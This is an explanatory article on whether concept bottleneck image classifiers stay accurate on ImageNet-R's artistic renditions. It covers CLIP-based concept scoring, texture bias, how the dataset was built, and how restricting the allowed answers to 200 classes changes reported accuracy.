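# Concept bottleneck models tested on artistic renditions of ImageNet classes

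## What a concept bottleneck model is, and why it might survive a change of style

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is an image classifier that first scores the image for each concept on a human-readable list, such as "stripes" or "hooves", and then chooses the class using only those scores. Researchers build such models mainly so that a person can check why the classifier gave its answer. Some also hope that a classifier that relies on stripes and hooves will still recognise a zebra when it is shown as a painting, a piece of embroidery or a plush toy. These are all *renditions*, meaning depictions of an object other than ordinary photographs of the real thing. The main test of this hope is ImageNet-R, a set of renditions of objects from ImageNet, the large collection of labelled photographs that has long been the standard benchmark for image classifiers.

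Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) named the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, though the idea is older. According to them, neural networks that go straight from pixels to label became more accurate than earlier versions for faces and animals. They write the model as two maps. The first, g, takes an image x to a list of k concept scores, and the second, f, takes those scores to a class. The prediction is f(g(x)), and f has no other access to x.

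A zebra is the usual example, and *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) breaks it down into "stripes", "white" and "black". In an invented example that uses stripes, hooves and mane, g scores a photograph of a zebra 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on the three concepts, and f computes a weighted sum of these scores for each class. The class "zebra" has a weight of 1 on each concept, for a total of 2.4, and "horse" has weights of −1, 1.5 and 1, for a total of 1.0, so the model answers "zebra". If g had scored stripes at 0.1, the totals would have been 1.6 for zebra and 1.8 for horse, and the model would have answered "horse". A person could then notice the wrong score and correct it by hand, which would change the answer back to "zebra". Koh and colleagues call this correction an intervention.

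### From hand-labelled concepts to CLIP

Koh and colleagues trained g on concept labels made by people. For birds, they used the Caltech-UCSD Birds collection (CUB), which has 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Crowdworkers had labelled each photograph for 312 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. These labels were noisy, since workers might call the same belly red or reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species, gave every bird of a species the same labels, and kept only the 112 attributes that held for at least ten species.

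They trained the two maps in three ways. The *independent* version trains f on the true concept labels, and the *sequential* version trains it on the scores that g produces. The *joint* version trains both maps together on a weighted sum of concept error and class error, so the concept scores can shift in whatever way improves classification.

Labelling on this scale is expensive, and most later CBMs avoid it with CLIP, a pair of networks from OpenAI that Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. The image encoder turns an image into a vector, and the text encoder turns a phrase into a vector in the same space. Radford and colleagues trained both on 400 million images paired with text from the internet. For each batch of N pairs, the training raised the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors)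 of the N true pairs and lowered it for the N² − N mismatched ones.

A trained CLIP can classify images in two ways. In *zero-shot classification*, the user writes a short text for each class, such as "A photo of a zebra.", and picks the class whose text vector is nearest the image vector. This takes no training on the task, and it got 76.2% of ImageNet right. For a *linear probe*, the user drops the text encoder, freezes the image encoder, and fits a linear classifier to its vectors with labelled training images. This raised accuracy on ImageNet to 85.4%.

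Concept scores are computed in the same way as zero-shot classification scores, with a phrase such as "a striped coat" in place of the class name. In *Language in a Bottle*, Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) also automated the list of concepts. They prompted the language model GPT-3 for 500 sentences about each class, cut the sentences into short phrases, removed the class names and selected a varied set of phrases that helped tell the classes apart. An image's score on a phrase is the dot product of their CLIP vectors, so g needs no training and only the linear map f is fitted to labelled images. This method is still used, with small changes. *CHOQOLATE* (2026), for example, also starts from two frozen encoders, a fixed list of text concepts and a trainable classifier on the similarities.

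Yang and colleagues mainly compared their concept model with the linear probe. On ordinary test images, the bottleneck lowered accuracy only slightly with full training data and raised it with very few examples. Averaged over eleven datasets, the concept model reached 85.72% against the probe's 87.38% when trained on all the images, and 63.35% against 51.69% when trained on one image per class.

The CBM has to be compared with a linear probe under a change of style too. In *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts*, Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2024) write the encoder's vector as φ(x), stack the concept vectors into a matrix C, and get class scores of WCφ(x) + b. A linear probe computes Vφ(x) + b. The only difference is that the CBM's matrix has to factor as WC, which restricts it when there are few concepts. If there are more concepts than φ(x) has coordinates,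 and the concept vectors span the space, every V can be factored this way. The restriction then disappears unless something else limits W, such as a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. A CBM without this restriction may do well on drawings simply because its encoder does, and a probe on the same encoder would test that.

### What kind of shift a change of style is

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is later used on. In *Failing Conceptually*, Wijaya, Kazhdan and colleagues (2021) call the training distribution the source and the later one the target. This definition covers many kinds of shift, and people often cite results about one kind as evidence about another.

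Noise, blur and pixelation degrade an image without changing what it depicts. A change of background puts the same object in a new setting, such as a seabird in a forest. New classes require the model to name something for which it had no training examples. Radford and colleagues point out that "zero-shot learning" used to mean this, before they extended the term to cover unseen datasets. A change of style keeps the classes but changes line, colour, texture, material and often proportion. A woodcut of a zebra, for example, is a new picture in another pose, perhaps on blank paper, rather than an altered photograph. A test on renditions therefore also changes the background in many images, and nobody can separate that effect from the effect of style afterwards.

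Choi and colleagues distinguish more formally between low-level shifts, which change the pixels but not the distribution of concept scores, and concept-level shifts, which change the scores but not the correct classes. A change of style can be either. An ink drawing of a zebra still has stripes, hooves and a mane, so it should count as a low-level shift however unlike a photograph it looks. A bronze zebra lacks the concepts "black" and "white" and may also lack stripes. That makes it a concept-level shift, and f has to predict the right class from scores unlike those it was trained on.

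### The argument for robustness

According to Choi and colleagues, a "central premise" of CBMs is that predictions made through concepts should, in theory, be less sensitive to irrelevant changes.

1. The concepts describe the object. Stripes and hooves belong to the zebra, and not to the savannah or the camera.
2. The object's parts persist in a rendition. Someone who draws a zebra draws the stripes.
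3. The concept scorer responds to the part, however the artist made it, so the scores on a drawing stay close to the scores on a photograph.
4. The class depends on the scores alone, so if they hold, the class holds.

The fourth step follows from how the model is built. The first depends on which concepts are on the list. Enouen and Galhotra, in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, warn that taking concepts from large pretrained models can bring in spurious ones. The list may also be too short. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn* (2021) raises the concern that expert concepts seldom capture everything that connects an image to its class. The second step holds for most drawings, except for colour and any features a cartoonist leaves out.

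The third premise can fail unnoticed. In a set of photographs, zebra stripes always come with short hair, soft edges and natural shading. One detector might respond to alternating dark and light bands, another to the fine texture of striped fur, and both would score perfectly on every training image. On a pencil sketch, however, the second might return the 0.1 that turned the zebra into a horse. Checking concept accuracy on more photographs would not reveal the problem. Koh and colleagues caution that a model that has learned spurious correlations can still have high concept accuracy on a skewed validation set. Their labelling also allows another shortcut, since every bird of a species has the same labels and g could get "red belly" right by recognising the species.

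There is direct evidence that CLIP's scores do something like this. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes an experiment on photographs of birds and images of monuments that compared the average CLIP score for a concept on images that contain it and images that do not. Within a class, the two averages could be almost identical, and failure rates reached 40–50%. The scores seemed to depend more on the class than on whether the part was visible. If the encoder places a drawing near "zebra", the stripes score may therefore stay high even if the drawing has no stripes, and the classifier will be right for a reason other than the one it displays. Good accuracy on drawings would then not establish the third premise.

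Some concepts also transfer to a new style better than others. *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that learned its concepts on plain computer-rendered shapes and was then trained further on scenes with textured surfaces. In the new scenes it got shape right 91% of the time and size 98.5%, but colour only 22%. These are toy scenes, and a CBM tested on ImageNet-R gets no further training on the new styles. Still, a CBM might plausibly recognise "four legs" in an embroidered animal more reliably than "brown fur".

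### The bird test with changed backgrounds

Much of the expectation comes from one experiment by Koh and colleagues. They built a dataset called TravelingBirds by cutting each bird in CUB out of its photograph and pasting it onto a scene from Places, a collection of images of locations. In training, each species had its own randomly chosen category of place. For the test they shuffled the assignment, so a species that had always appeared on a forest path might now appear in a coffee shop. The test is deliberately harsh, because in training a model can identify the species from the background alone.

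The table compares the error rates with those on ordinary CUB photographs. The standard model is the same network trained only on species labels.

| Model | Species error, TravelingBirds | Species error, ordinary CUB | Concept error, TravelingBirds | Concept error, ordinary CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.627 | 0.175 | – | – |
| Joint CBM | 0.482 | 0.199 | 0.069 | 0.031 |
| Sequential CBM | 0.496 | 0.243 | 0.072 | 0.034 |
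| Independent CBM | 0.482 | 0.240 | 0.072 | 0.034 |

The ordinary CUB figures come from models trained on the ordinary photographs, so comparing across columns does not show how a single model's error changes. The relevant comparison is within the first column, where the concept models' error rates were 13 to 15 percentage points lower than the standard model's, a difference far larger than the spread between training runs. The concept models were still wrong about half the time. A linear CBM in *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) has a similar error rate of 48.2% (51.8% accuracy) on the same data.

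Koh and colleagues attribute the gain to species sharing concepts. Each species appears against only one kind of background, but many species have black wings, so images of black wings include forests, kitchens and beaches, and the background does little to help a detector identify them. They call this a "toy experiment" and would not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust.

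Later work supports this caution. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) includes a test on waterbirds and landbirds with swapped backgrounds. The concept list covered the background as well as the bird, and the models relied on both. Retraining a linear CBM on the bird concepts alone raised its performance on the worst-served groups by about 0.13. Choi and colleagues found that concept models built on large pretrained encoders fell behind both zero-shot classification and the linear probe under a concept-level shift. In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared a CBM with a standard classifier on the same backbone, using generated images altered to varying degrees. On birds, the CBM changed its answer more often at every strength of alteration, although only one of the differences remained significant after correction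 for multiple tests. On a set of ten everyday classes, neither model changed its answer much. None of these studies tested a change of style, but they give reason to doubt that a bottleneck by itself makes a model robust.

Koh and colleagues' result is also limited as evidence about renditions, because they changed the background but left the bird a photograph. Their explanation does not extend to style either. Sharing a concept among many species separates it from the background because the backgrounds differ from species to species. In a training set of photographs, the style does not differ. Black wings, stripes and hooves appear as photographs in every class that has them, so sharing these concepts among classes cannot teach a detector to ignore style. If a CBM trained on photographs does recognise an embroidered zebra, the ability must come from somewhere else, most likely the image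 encoder and its pretraining.

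## How ImageNet-R was built

The people who labelled images for ImageNet had instructions to accept "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc.", which kept most renditions out of the training data. Renditions could therefore test whether a classifier trained on the photographs still recognised the same objects in other styles. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-Renditions, or ImageNet-R, a test-only set of 30,000 renditions covering 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The paper compared results on this set with results on the ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same classes, known as ImageNet-200.

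The standard for ImageNet-R was human vision. People recognise scenes in line drawings as quickly and accurately as in photographs, and chimpanzees have also recognised shapes in line drawings.

### The 200 classes

Hendrycks and colleagues left out four fifths of ImageNet's classes for several reasons. ImageNet already had many renditions of a few classes, such as "triceratops", which was excluded. Other classes rarely appear in art, and renditions of strawberries were easier to find than renditions of radiators. Some classes are also so similar, such as Norwich and Norfolk terriers, that annotators would have mislabeled many drawings if all 1,000 classes had been kept. With the smaller set, a model's errors are also more likely to be egregious.

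The list follows this last principle only loosely. More than half of the 200 classes are animals, including 31 dog breeds. The list omits both terriers but includes the toy and standard poodles, the collie and border collie, and the golden and Labrador retrievers. A cartoon often lacks the detail that separates such pairs, so a person might also make some of the errors that a model makes on ImageNet-R.

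The choice also favours things that people like to draw, stitch and tattoo. Many of these, such as the zebra, the panda, the lighthouse and the electric guitar, have a well-known outline or marking that is recognisable even when simplified. Models are therefore probably more accurate on ImageNet-R than they would be on renditions of all 1,000 classes. The choice of classes may help concept models in particular, since "black and white stripes" identifies a zebra far better than any short phrase identifies a radiator.

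Having fewer classes also makes the task easier. In *Caption Supervision Enables Robust Learners*, Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022) found that models trained like CLIP can score higher on ImageNet-R than on all of ImageNet. One such model, trained on about 14 million captioned images from the LAION collection, got 35.1% of ImageNet right and 42.5% of ImageNet-R. Because ImageNet has 1,000 classes and ImageNet-R has 200, these scores don't show that the model was better at drawings than at photographs. ImageNet-200 is the fairer comparison, though the result still depends on which classes the model may answer with.

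### Searching and filtering

Hendrycks and colleagues found most of the images on Flickr, a photo-sharing site, by searching for a class name together with a style word. The style words included "art", "cartoon", "graffiti", "embroidery", "origami", "painting", "plush object", "sculpture", "tattoo", "toy" and "video game". Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then picked out the actual renditions of lighthouses from the results of a search such as "lighthouse cartoon". In a second round, graduate students removed images that had a wrong label or fit more than one label.

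The team then added line drawings from an earlier collection, ImageNet-Sketch. They left out mirrored duplicates, completely black images and the "pirate ship" class, because ImageNet-Sketch contained the wrong images for that class. The pirate ship renditions in ImageNet-R come from the team's own searches.

The filters make the test cleaner but somewhat easier. A worker who already knows a picture should show a lighthouse will keep it only if the lighthouse is recognisable, so the most abstract images drop out. The rule against multiple labels removes scenes that contain several classes, such as a painting of a zebra and a lion. As a result of the filtering, most of the remaining errors come from the model. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, argue that an ideal classifier should lose little accuracy on a shifted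 test set whose labels people have checked this thoroughly.

The style words brought in very different kinds of picture. A search for plush objects or sculptures mostly returns photographs of solid things, with real light and shadows and often a real room behind them, while a cartoon or video game screenshot may have none of these. Hendrycks and colleagues nevertheless report a single error rate over all styles, and they describe no quota for the number of images of each style in a class. If most of the zebras were plush toys and most of the violins were line drawings, a difference in accuracy between the two classes could come from the style as easily as from the object.

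### What changes along with the style

In ImageNet-R, framing, pose and background change along with style, because the dataset has no matched pairs, such as a photograph and a painting of the same zebra in the same pose and setting. Its scores therefore cannot separate the effect of style from the effects of the other changes.

In the same paper, Hendrycks and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison on shopfronts from Google StreetView, changing the camera, the year or the country while holding the other two constant. A standard network's error rate was 27.2% on shopfronts like those it was trained on, 28.6% when only the camera was older, and 56.7% when the shops were in France. ImageNet-R does not let researchers separate the effects of individual factors in this way.

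The source of the images also changed, though less than it might seem, since Flickr supplied many of ImageNet's photographs too. Feuer and colleagues mention a project that attached Flickr captions to nearly 450,000 of them. But the search terms, dates and annotators were different, and a new collection can lower accuracy even when the style stays the same. Models did 11 to 14% worse on ImageNetV2, a later attempt to reproduce the ImageNet test set with new photographs. A reanalysis attributed most of that drop to statistical bias in how its makers selected the images, and estimated the rest at 3.6%. A standard network lost 56 points on ImageNet-R, far more than either figure, so renditions must be much harder for it than new photographs, even if style is not the only reason.

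### Other collections of renditions

ImageNet-Sketch covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so it doesn't favor those that are easy to draw. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019) describes collecting 50 images for each class by searching Google Images for "sketch of" and the class name. Because every class has the same number of images, a radiator counts as much as a strawberry in the score. However, the images are less varied. *LEVI* (2024) describes them as black and white, in which case a concept such as "brown fur" can never be visible in them.

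ImageNet-R includes drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, so good results on both sets are not independent confirmations. The scores are also not directly comparable, because ImageNet-Sketch has five times as many classes. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, tested a ResNet-50, a standard image network, trained only on ImageNet photographs. It classified 36.2% of ImageNet-R and 24.1% of ImageNet-Sketch correctly.

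Stylized ImageNet consists of ImageNet photographs passed through artistic filters that destroy the usual link between an object's surface texture and its class. Each filtered image can be compared with its original photograph, whereas ImageNet-R has no such pairs. The filters roughly preserve pose, outline and layout, so this comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of texture. But a filtered photograph of a zebra still has the proportions of a real zebra, and no artist has chosen which of its features to draw.

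Training on filtered images helped a ResNet-50 very little with the handmade pictures in ImageNet-R. Gavrikov and Keuper tested a model trained entirely on such images, and it scored 40.2% on ImageNet-R, compared with 36.2% for the ordinary ResNet-50. On a version of Stylized ImageNet with 16 broad classes, the same training raised accuracy from 37.1% to 90.9%.

DomainNet, another common benchmark, sorts its images into six domains, including photographs, paintings, sketches and clip art. Researchers can train on one domain and test on another, which gives them a separate score for each style. Its 345 classes differ from ImageNet's, so researchers must retrain an ImageNet classifier or map between the two class lists before testing it on DomainNet. They can test any ImageNet classifier on ImageNet-R without either step.

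### The first results

Hendrycks and colleagues first tested a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs. It misclassified 7.9% of the images in ImageNet-200 and 63.9% of those in ImageNet-R. They then tried several methods other researchers had proposed to make networks more robust. Most were forms of *data augmentation*, which means training on altered copies of the images, with or without the originals.

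- Speckle noise multiplies each pixel by a random factor.
- Style transfer repaints the training photographs in the styles of artworks.
- AugMix applies random combinations of simple operations, such as shifting the image or reducing its number of colours.
- DeepAugment, the team's own method, sends each photograph through a network made for compressing or sharpening images, after damaging that network at random, for example by setting some of its weights to zero. The object stays recognisable but its surface comes out distorted.
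- Adversarial training uses images with tiny changes chosen to mislead the network as much as possible.

The table gives their error rates. The gap is the error on ImageNet-R minus the error on ImageNet-200, in percentage points.

| Model | ImageNet-R error (%) | ImageNet-200 error (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 63.9 | 7.9 | 56.0 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 68.6 | 25.1 | 43.5 |
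| ResNet-50, pretraining on ImageNet-21K | 62.8 | 7.0 | 55.8 |
| ResNet-50, speckle noise | 62.1 | 8.1 | 54.0 |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 58.9 | 7.1 | 51.8 |
| ResNet-50, style transfer | 58.5 | 8.9 | 49.6 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment | 57.8 | 7.5 | 50.3 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.2 | 8.0 | 45.2 |
| ResNet-152 (larger) | 58.7 | 6.8 | 51.9 |
| ResNeXt-101 (larger) | 57.5 | 6.2 | 51.3 |
| ResNeXt-101, DeepAugment and AugMix | 47.9 | 6.1 | 41.8 |

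Style transfer, AugMix and DeepAugment each lowered the error on renditions by 5 to 6 points, and DeepAugment with AugMix lowered it by almost 11. Speckle noise lowered it by less than 2. Moving to a ResNet-152, which has more than twice as many parameters, helped about as much as AugMix. The gains from augmentation and size largely added up, since DeepAugment with AugMix lowered the error of the bigger ResNeXt-101 by nearly 10 points, though that network still got almost half of the renditions wrong.

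Adversarial training gave the smallest gap between error on photographs and error on renditions of any ResNet-50 in the table, but also the highest error on renditions. The gap was small because the training made the network much worse at photographs, so a small gap alone doesn't show that a model is good.

Pretraining on more labelled photographs helped surprisingly little. ImageNet-21K has about ten times as many images as the usual training set, but pretraining on it reduced error on ImageNet-R by only 1.1 points. Pretraining on about a billion Instagram images cut the ResNeXt-101's error from 57.5% to 24.2%, but Instagram has many artistic renditions, and Hendrycks and colleagues could not tell whether ImageNet-R was a real distribution shift for that model.

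These results bear on a dispute about whether artificially altering training images helps models handle changes that occur naturally. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models and concluded that it mostly does not. They fitted a trend line to standard models to predict accuracy on a shifted test set from accuracy on ordinary photographs, and they called accuracy beyond that prediction effective robustness. On most natural shifts, including new photographs of the same classes, models trained on altered images stayed close to the line. On ImageNet-R, however, a network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix was 11.2 points above it. Altering the training images therefore seems to help with renditions but not much with new photographs.

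### Texture bias

Hendrycks and colleagues attribute this pattern to *texture bias*, the tendency of image networks to identify objects more by their surface than by their shape. In photographs, fur, feathers and metal are reliable clues to the class, and a network can do very well by learning them. An embroidered zebra has a zebra's outline but the texture of thread, so a network that has learned to rely on fur loses its best clue, while a person still recognizes the animal. Basart, one of the makers of ImageNet-R, describes the set as one that "emphasizes shape over texture" in the dissertation *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021).

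The idea comes from an earlier experiment by Geirhos and colleagues with images whose shape and texture belong to different classes, such as a bear with the texture of a clock. A network that classifies this image as a bear has used its shape, and one that classifies it as a clock has used its texture. The *shape bias* is the number of shape classifications divided by the total number of shape and texture classifications. Gavrikov and Keuper report an average of 0.96 for people and 0.21 for an ordinary ResNet-50.

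Several of the first results fit this explanation. The augmentations that worked best disturb texture, and they do not need to look like art. Hendrycks and colleagues also tried a version of DeepAugment that used untrained networks with random weights to distort the images. It lowered the error on ImageNet-R to 57.6%, slightly better than the original's 57.8%, although the classifier had seen only photographs with distorted textures and no paintings or drawings. When the shift did not affect texture, the benefit mostly disappeared. On the French shopfronts, DeepAugment raised the error from 56.7% to 59.1%, and AugMix lowered it only to 55.4%.

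This evidence is indirect, because an error rate does not show which clue a network used, and the augmentations alter colours and edges as well as texture. To look for a more direct connection, Gavrikov and Keuper measured the shape bias of 48 ResNet-50 networks trained in different ways and compared it with their average accuracy on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and Stylized ImageNet. Among the networks without adversarial training, those with more shape bias tended to be more accurate, though the correlation was moderate. Among the adversarially trained networks, accuracy rose with shape bias up to about 0.5 and then fell.

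Two of their networks show that texture bias is only loosely connected to accuracy on ImageNet-R. The one trained only on filtered images had a shape bias of 0.81. It got just 60.2% of ordinary ImageNet right, against 76.2% for the standard network, but beat the standard network on ImageNet-R by 4 points, so relying on shape evidently helped. The other, trained with a newer recipe from the software library torchvision, relied on texture even more than the standard network did, with a shape bias of 0.17. It still got 41.6% of ImageNet-R right, slightly more than the network trained on filtered images. It was also much better at photographs, with 80.3% on ImageNet, and some of that general skill apparently carried over to renditions. Texture bias is therefore a plausible cause of the losses on ImageNet-R, but a network can improve on renditions without losing the bias.

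Texture bias could cause a concept bottleneck model's "stripes" detector to learn striped fur instead of stripes in general. If the image encoder's vector mostly records texture, well-chosen concept words cannot recover the missing information about shape. ImageNet-R images have class labels but no concept labels, so the dataset can reveal the resulting errors only in class predictions.

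## Which classes the model learns and which it may answer

ImageNet-R has only class labels, so a concept bottleneck model's score on it depends on which classes the model may choose from. An ordinary ImageNet classifier chooses from 1,000 classes, but ImageNet-R contains images of only 200 of them. Researchers handle this mismatch in several ways, which can give quite different scores for the same network, and they do not always report which one they used.

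### Four versions of the test

Two versions of the test use a classifier trained on photographs of all 1,000 classes. Under *restricted scoring*, the researcher ignores the outputs for the 800 classes that ImageNet-R lacks and takes the class with the highest remaining output as the answer. This tests whether an existing classifier can tell the other 200 classes apart in drawings and toys. Under *open scoring*, the answer is the class with the highest of all 1,000 outputs. This tests whether the classifier can identify the object when no classes are ruled out, which is closer to ordinary use.

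In *200-class training*, the classifier trains only on photographs of the 200 classes and has only 200 outputs. This tests how well a classifier built for these classes carries over from photographs to renditions. The model differs from an ImageNet classifier because it has less to learn. For example, it doesn't have to tell a goldfish from a tench, because the tench is outside the 200 classes.

Some researchers train models on the renditions themselves. In continual learning, where a model must learn new classes in stages without forgetting the old ones, they split ImageNet-R into a training set and a test set. A model then learns to recognize cartoon lighthouses from other cartoon lighthouses. Its score measures how well it learns and remembers renditions, not how well it handles the shift from photographs, so the score cannot be compared with scores from the other versions. Some software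 prevents this use, such as the loading code in *base imagenet shift dataset*, which stops with an error if anyone tries to train on the images.

For zero-shot classification with CLIP, the only choice is which class names to write prompts for. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) wrote one for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes when they tested CLIP models in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*. Writing prompts for only the 200 classes in ImageNet-R would have been restricted scoring. In another experiment, they compared models with people on photographs from ten classes. The people chose among ten names, so a fair comparison required restricting the models to those ten as well.

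### One goldfish, two scores

Suppose a classifier trained on all of ImageNet receives a cartoon of a goldfish and produces the scores below. These are invented scores for real classes.

| Class | Invented score | In ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| Comic book | 3.6 | No |
| Goldfish | 3.1 | Yes |
| Clown fish | 2.2 | Yes |
| Tench | 1.0 | No |

Under open scoring, the model's answer is "comic book", which counts as an error. Restricted scoring excludes "comic book" and "tench", so the answer becomes "goldfish" and counts as correct, although the model and its outputs are the same.

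"Comic book" is a reasonable answer, since the picture may well come from one. ImageNet also has classes for teddy bears and pillows, neither of which is in ImageNet-R, so the classifier can similarly answer "teddy bear" for a plush panda or "pillow" for a zebra embroidered on a cushion. Open scoring partly tests whether the classifier names the depicted animal or the object the artist made. Restricted scoring is probably the better choice for finding out whether the model recognised the goldfish, but open scoring is needed to find out what the model would output in use.

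Restricting the answers can never turn a correct answer into a wrong one. If "goldfish" has the highest score of all 1,000 classes, it also has the highest score of the 200. The two accuracies are therefore related in a simple way:

restricted accuracy = open accuracy + share of images where the open answer lies outside the 200 and the best of the 200 is correct

Restricting the model's answers to the 200 classes can raise accuracy by at most the share of images for which its unrestricted answer falls outside them. It does not help when the model confuses two of the 200 classes. If the classifier had given "clown fish" a score of 3.7, it would have been wrong with or without the restriction.

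Restriction also changes how confident a model appears. Classifiers usually turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. If the table held all the classes that mattered, the goldfish would have a probability of 31% under open scoring and 71% under restricted scoring. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022), a paper about small add-on networks for estimating uncertainty, describes removing the other classes' scores before taking the softmax for two related test sets. Removing them afterward would give the same accuracy.

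### The same network at 23.9% and 7.9% error

Hendrycks and colleagues report that their standard ResNet-50 misclassified 23.9% of the test photographs in all of ImageNet, but only 7.9% of those in ImageNet-200. Other networks in their tables show a similar drop, from 20.7% to 6.2% for the larger ResNeXt-101 and from 46.2% to 25.1% for the adversarially trained ResNet-50.

The difference between the two error rates probably has two causes. The 200 classes may be easier to recognise than the average ImageNet class, and restricted scoring would remove 800 possible wrong answers. These effects can't be separated using the two error rates alone. ImageNet has the same number of test photographs for every class, so if Hendrycks and colleagues had used open scoring throughout, an error of 7.9% on the 200 classes would imply 27.9% on the other 800. That is possible, since they left out some classes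 that people find hard to tell apart. But they kept 31 dog breeds, and a ResNet-50 choosing among all of ImageNet's breeds would probably make more mistakes on them than an overall error of 7.9% suggests.

Comparing a score on ImageNet-R with the usual score on all of ImageNet therefore underestimates the loss in accuracy. The ResNet-50's error was 63.9% on renditions, 40 points above its error on all of ImageNet and 56 points above its error on photographs of the same classes.

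### Do standard evaluations train on only 200 classes?

In *DCBM*, Prasse, Knab and colleagues (2025) trained a concept bottleneck model on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and tested it on ImageNet-R. Their data-efficient visual concept bottleneck model (DCBM) takes its concepts from groups of similar image crops instead of written phrases. They present their test as harder than the usual one. They write that standard evaluations "train the model exclusively on the classes evaluated in IN-R", citing Hendrycks and colleagues.

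The cited paper contradicts this. Hendrycks and colleagues list 1,281,167 training images for ImageNet-R, which is the full 2012 ImageNet training set of 1,000 classes, and they describe ImageNet-R as a test set for ImageNet classifiers. They also report results for the same networks on blurred and noisy photographs from all 1,000 classes. Other research groups had already trained some of these networks, such as the adversarially trained ResNet-50 and the ResNeXt-101 that was pretrained on Instagram images before its final training on ImageNet. The description of the project's code repository, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *ImageNet-R(endition) and DeepAugment (ICCV 2021)*, also calls each released model an "ImageNet classifier".

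Prasse and colleagues therefore followed the original practice by training on 1,000 classes, and this put their model at no disadvantage against the networks that Hendrycks and colleagues tested. The confusion may come from the name ImageNet-200, which could be mistaken for a training set. Restricted scoring and 200-class training are also easy to mix up because both leave 200 possible answers.

Hendrycks and colleagues do not explain in their paper how they got from 1,000 outputs to 200, but they most likely used restricted scoring. They followed an earlier paper on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that a ResNet-50 gets wrong, in choosing their classes. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* attributes the practice of restricting answers on ImageNet-A to the same research group. Gavrikov and Keuper also report 36.2% accuracy for an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet-R, almost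 the same as the 36.1% in the original paper, which suggests that both used the same scoring.

At least one later paper, *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023), states explicitly which classes the model may answer. It describes training a CLIP model further on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, then testing it on ImageNet-R and four other datasets. Where a test set covers only some of ImageNet's classes, the model's answer is the most probable class within that subset.

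The software that researchers use to load ImageNet-R can also affect which classes a model may answer. TensorFlow's dataset catalogue labels each rendition with its number in the list of 1,000 classes, so a researcher who compares the model's highest output with that label uses open scoring by default. Apple's *Source code for data.datasets.classification.imagenet_r* lists the positions of the 200 classes among the 1,000, which someone could use to restrict the answers, but the general code for such datasets sets the number of classes to 1,000. Two groups could therefore test the same model on the same images and report different accuracies.

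The TensorFlow catalogue also describes ImageNet-R as keeping only images that ResNet-50 models misclassify. That cannot be true, since a ResNet-50 classifies more than a third of the images correctly, and Hendrycks and colleagues describe no such filter. The description does fit ImageNet-A. If ImageNet-R had been filtered this way, the ResNet-50's high error would result from the selection.

Prasse and colleagues seem to have had open scoring in mind. They expect that training on only the 200 classes would help DCBM avoid "confusion" with the 800 ImageNet classes missing from ImageNet-R (they say 600), and a model can confuse a rendition with a missing class only if it may answer with that class. If they used open scoring, their error rates on renditions are not directly comparable with those of Hendrycks and colleagues. Restricted scoring would have lowered their error rates or left them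 the same.

### Fewer answers or a different model

A researcher could use three scores to separate the effect of allowing fewer answers from the effect of different training. They would score a model trained on 1,000 classes twice, first allowing all 1,000 classes as answers and then allowing only 200. The difference between these scores is the effect of allowing fewer answers. They would then score a second model trained on only those 200 classes. The difference between its score and the first model's restricted score is the effect of different training. Comparing the second model's score with the first model's unrestricted score would combine both effects.

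The nearest measurement of the first effect, reported in *SpecDrop* (2026), uses photographs. ImageNet classifiers could answer only with classes from the image's own broad category. One network's accuracy rose 8.08 points without retraining, from 73.36% to 81.44%, and a second network's rose 7.28 points. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, an ordinary network answered outside the right category 16.3% of the time, so this kind of restriction could have raised its accuracy by at most 16.3 points.

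These gains can't be used to estimate the gain on ImageNet-R, because the restriction was different. In *SpecDrop*, the allowed answers depended on the image and so revealed its category. Restricted scoring on ImageNet-R allows the same 200 answers for every image, from goldfish to grand pianos, so a cartoon dog could still be classified as a violin. But the category restriction also kept every close relative of the right class as a possible answer, and about 70% of the first network's errors remained. The 200 classes of ImageNet-R leave out many close relatives, such as the Norwich and Norfolk terriers, so restricted scoring could remove errors that the category restriction did not.

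The restriction's effect could also be larger or smaller on renditions than on photographs. A classifier makes many more errors on renditions, so the restriction has more to correct, and some of those errors may be answers like "comic book" or "teddy bear". But a network that fails to recognize the object at all may not rank the right class second, in which case removing its first answer doesn't help. The accuracy gap between photographs and renditions shrinks only if the restriction corrects a larger share of all renditions than of all photographs.

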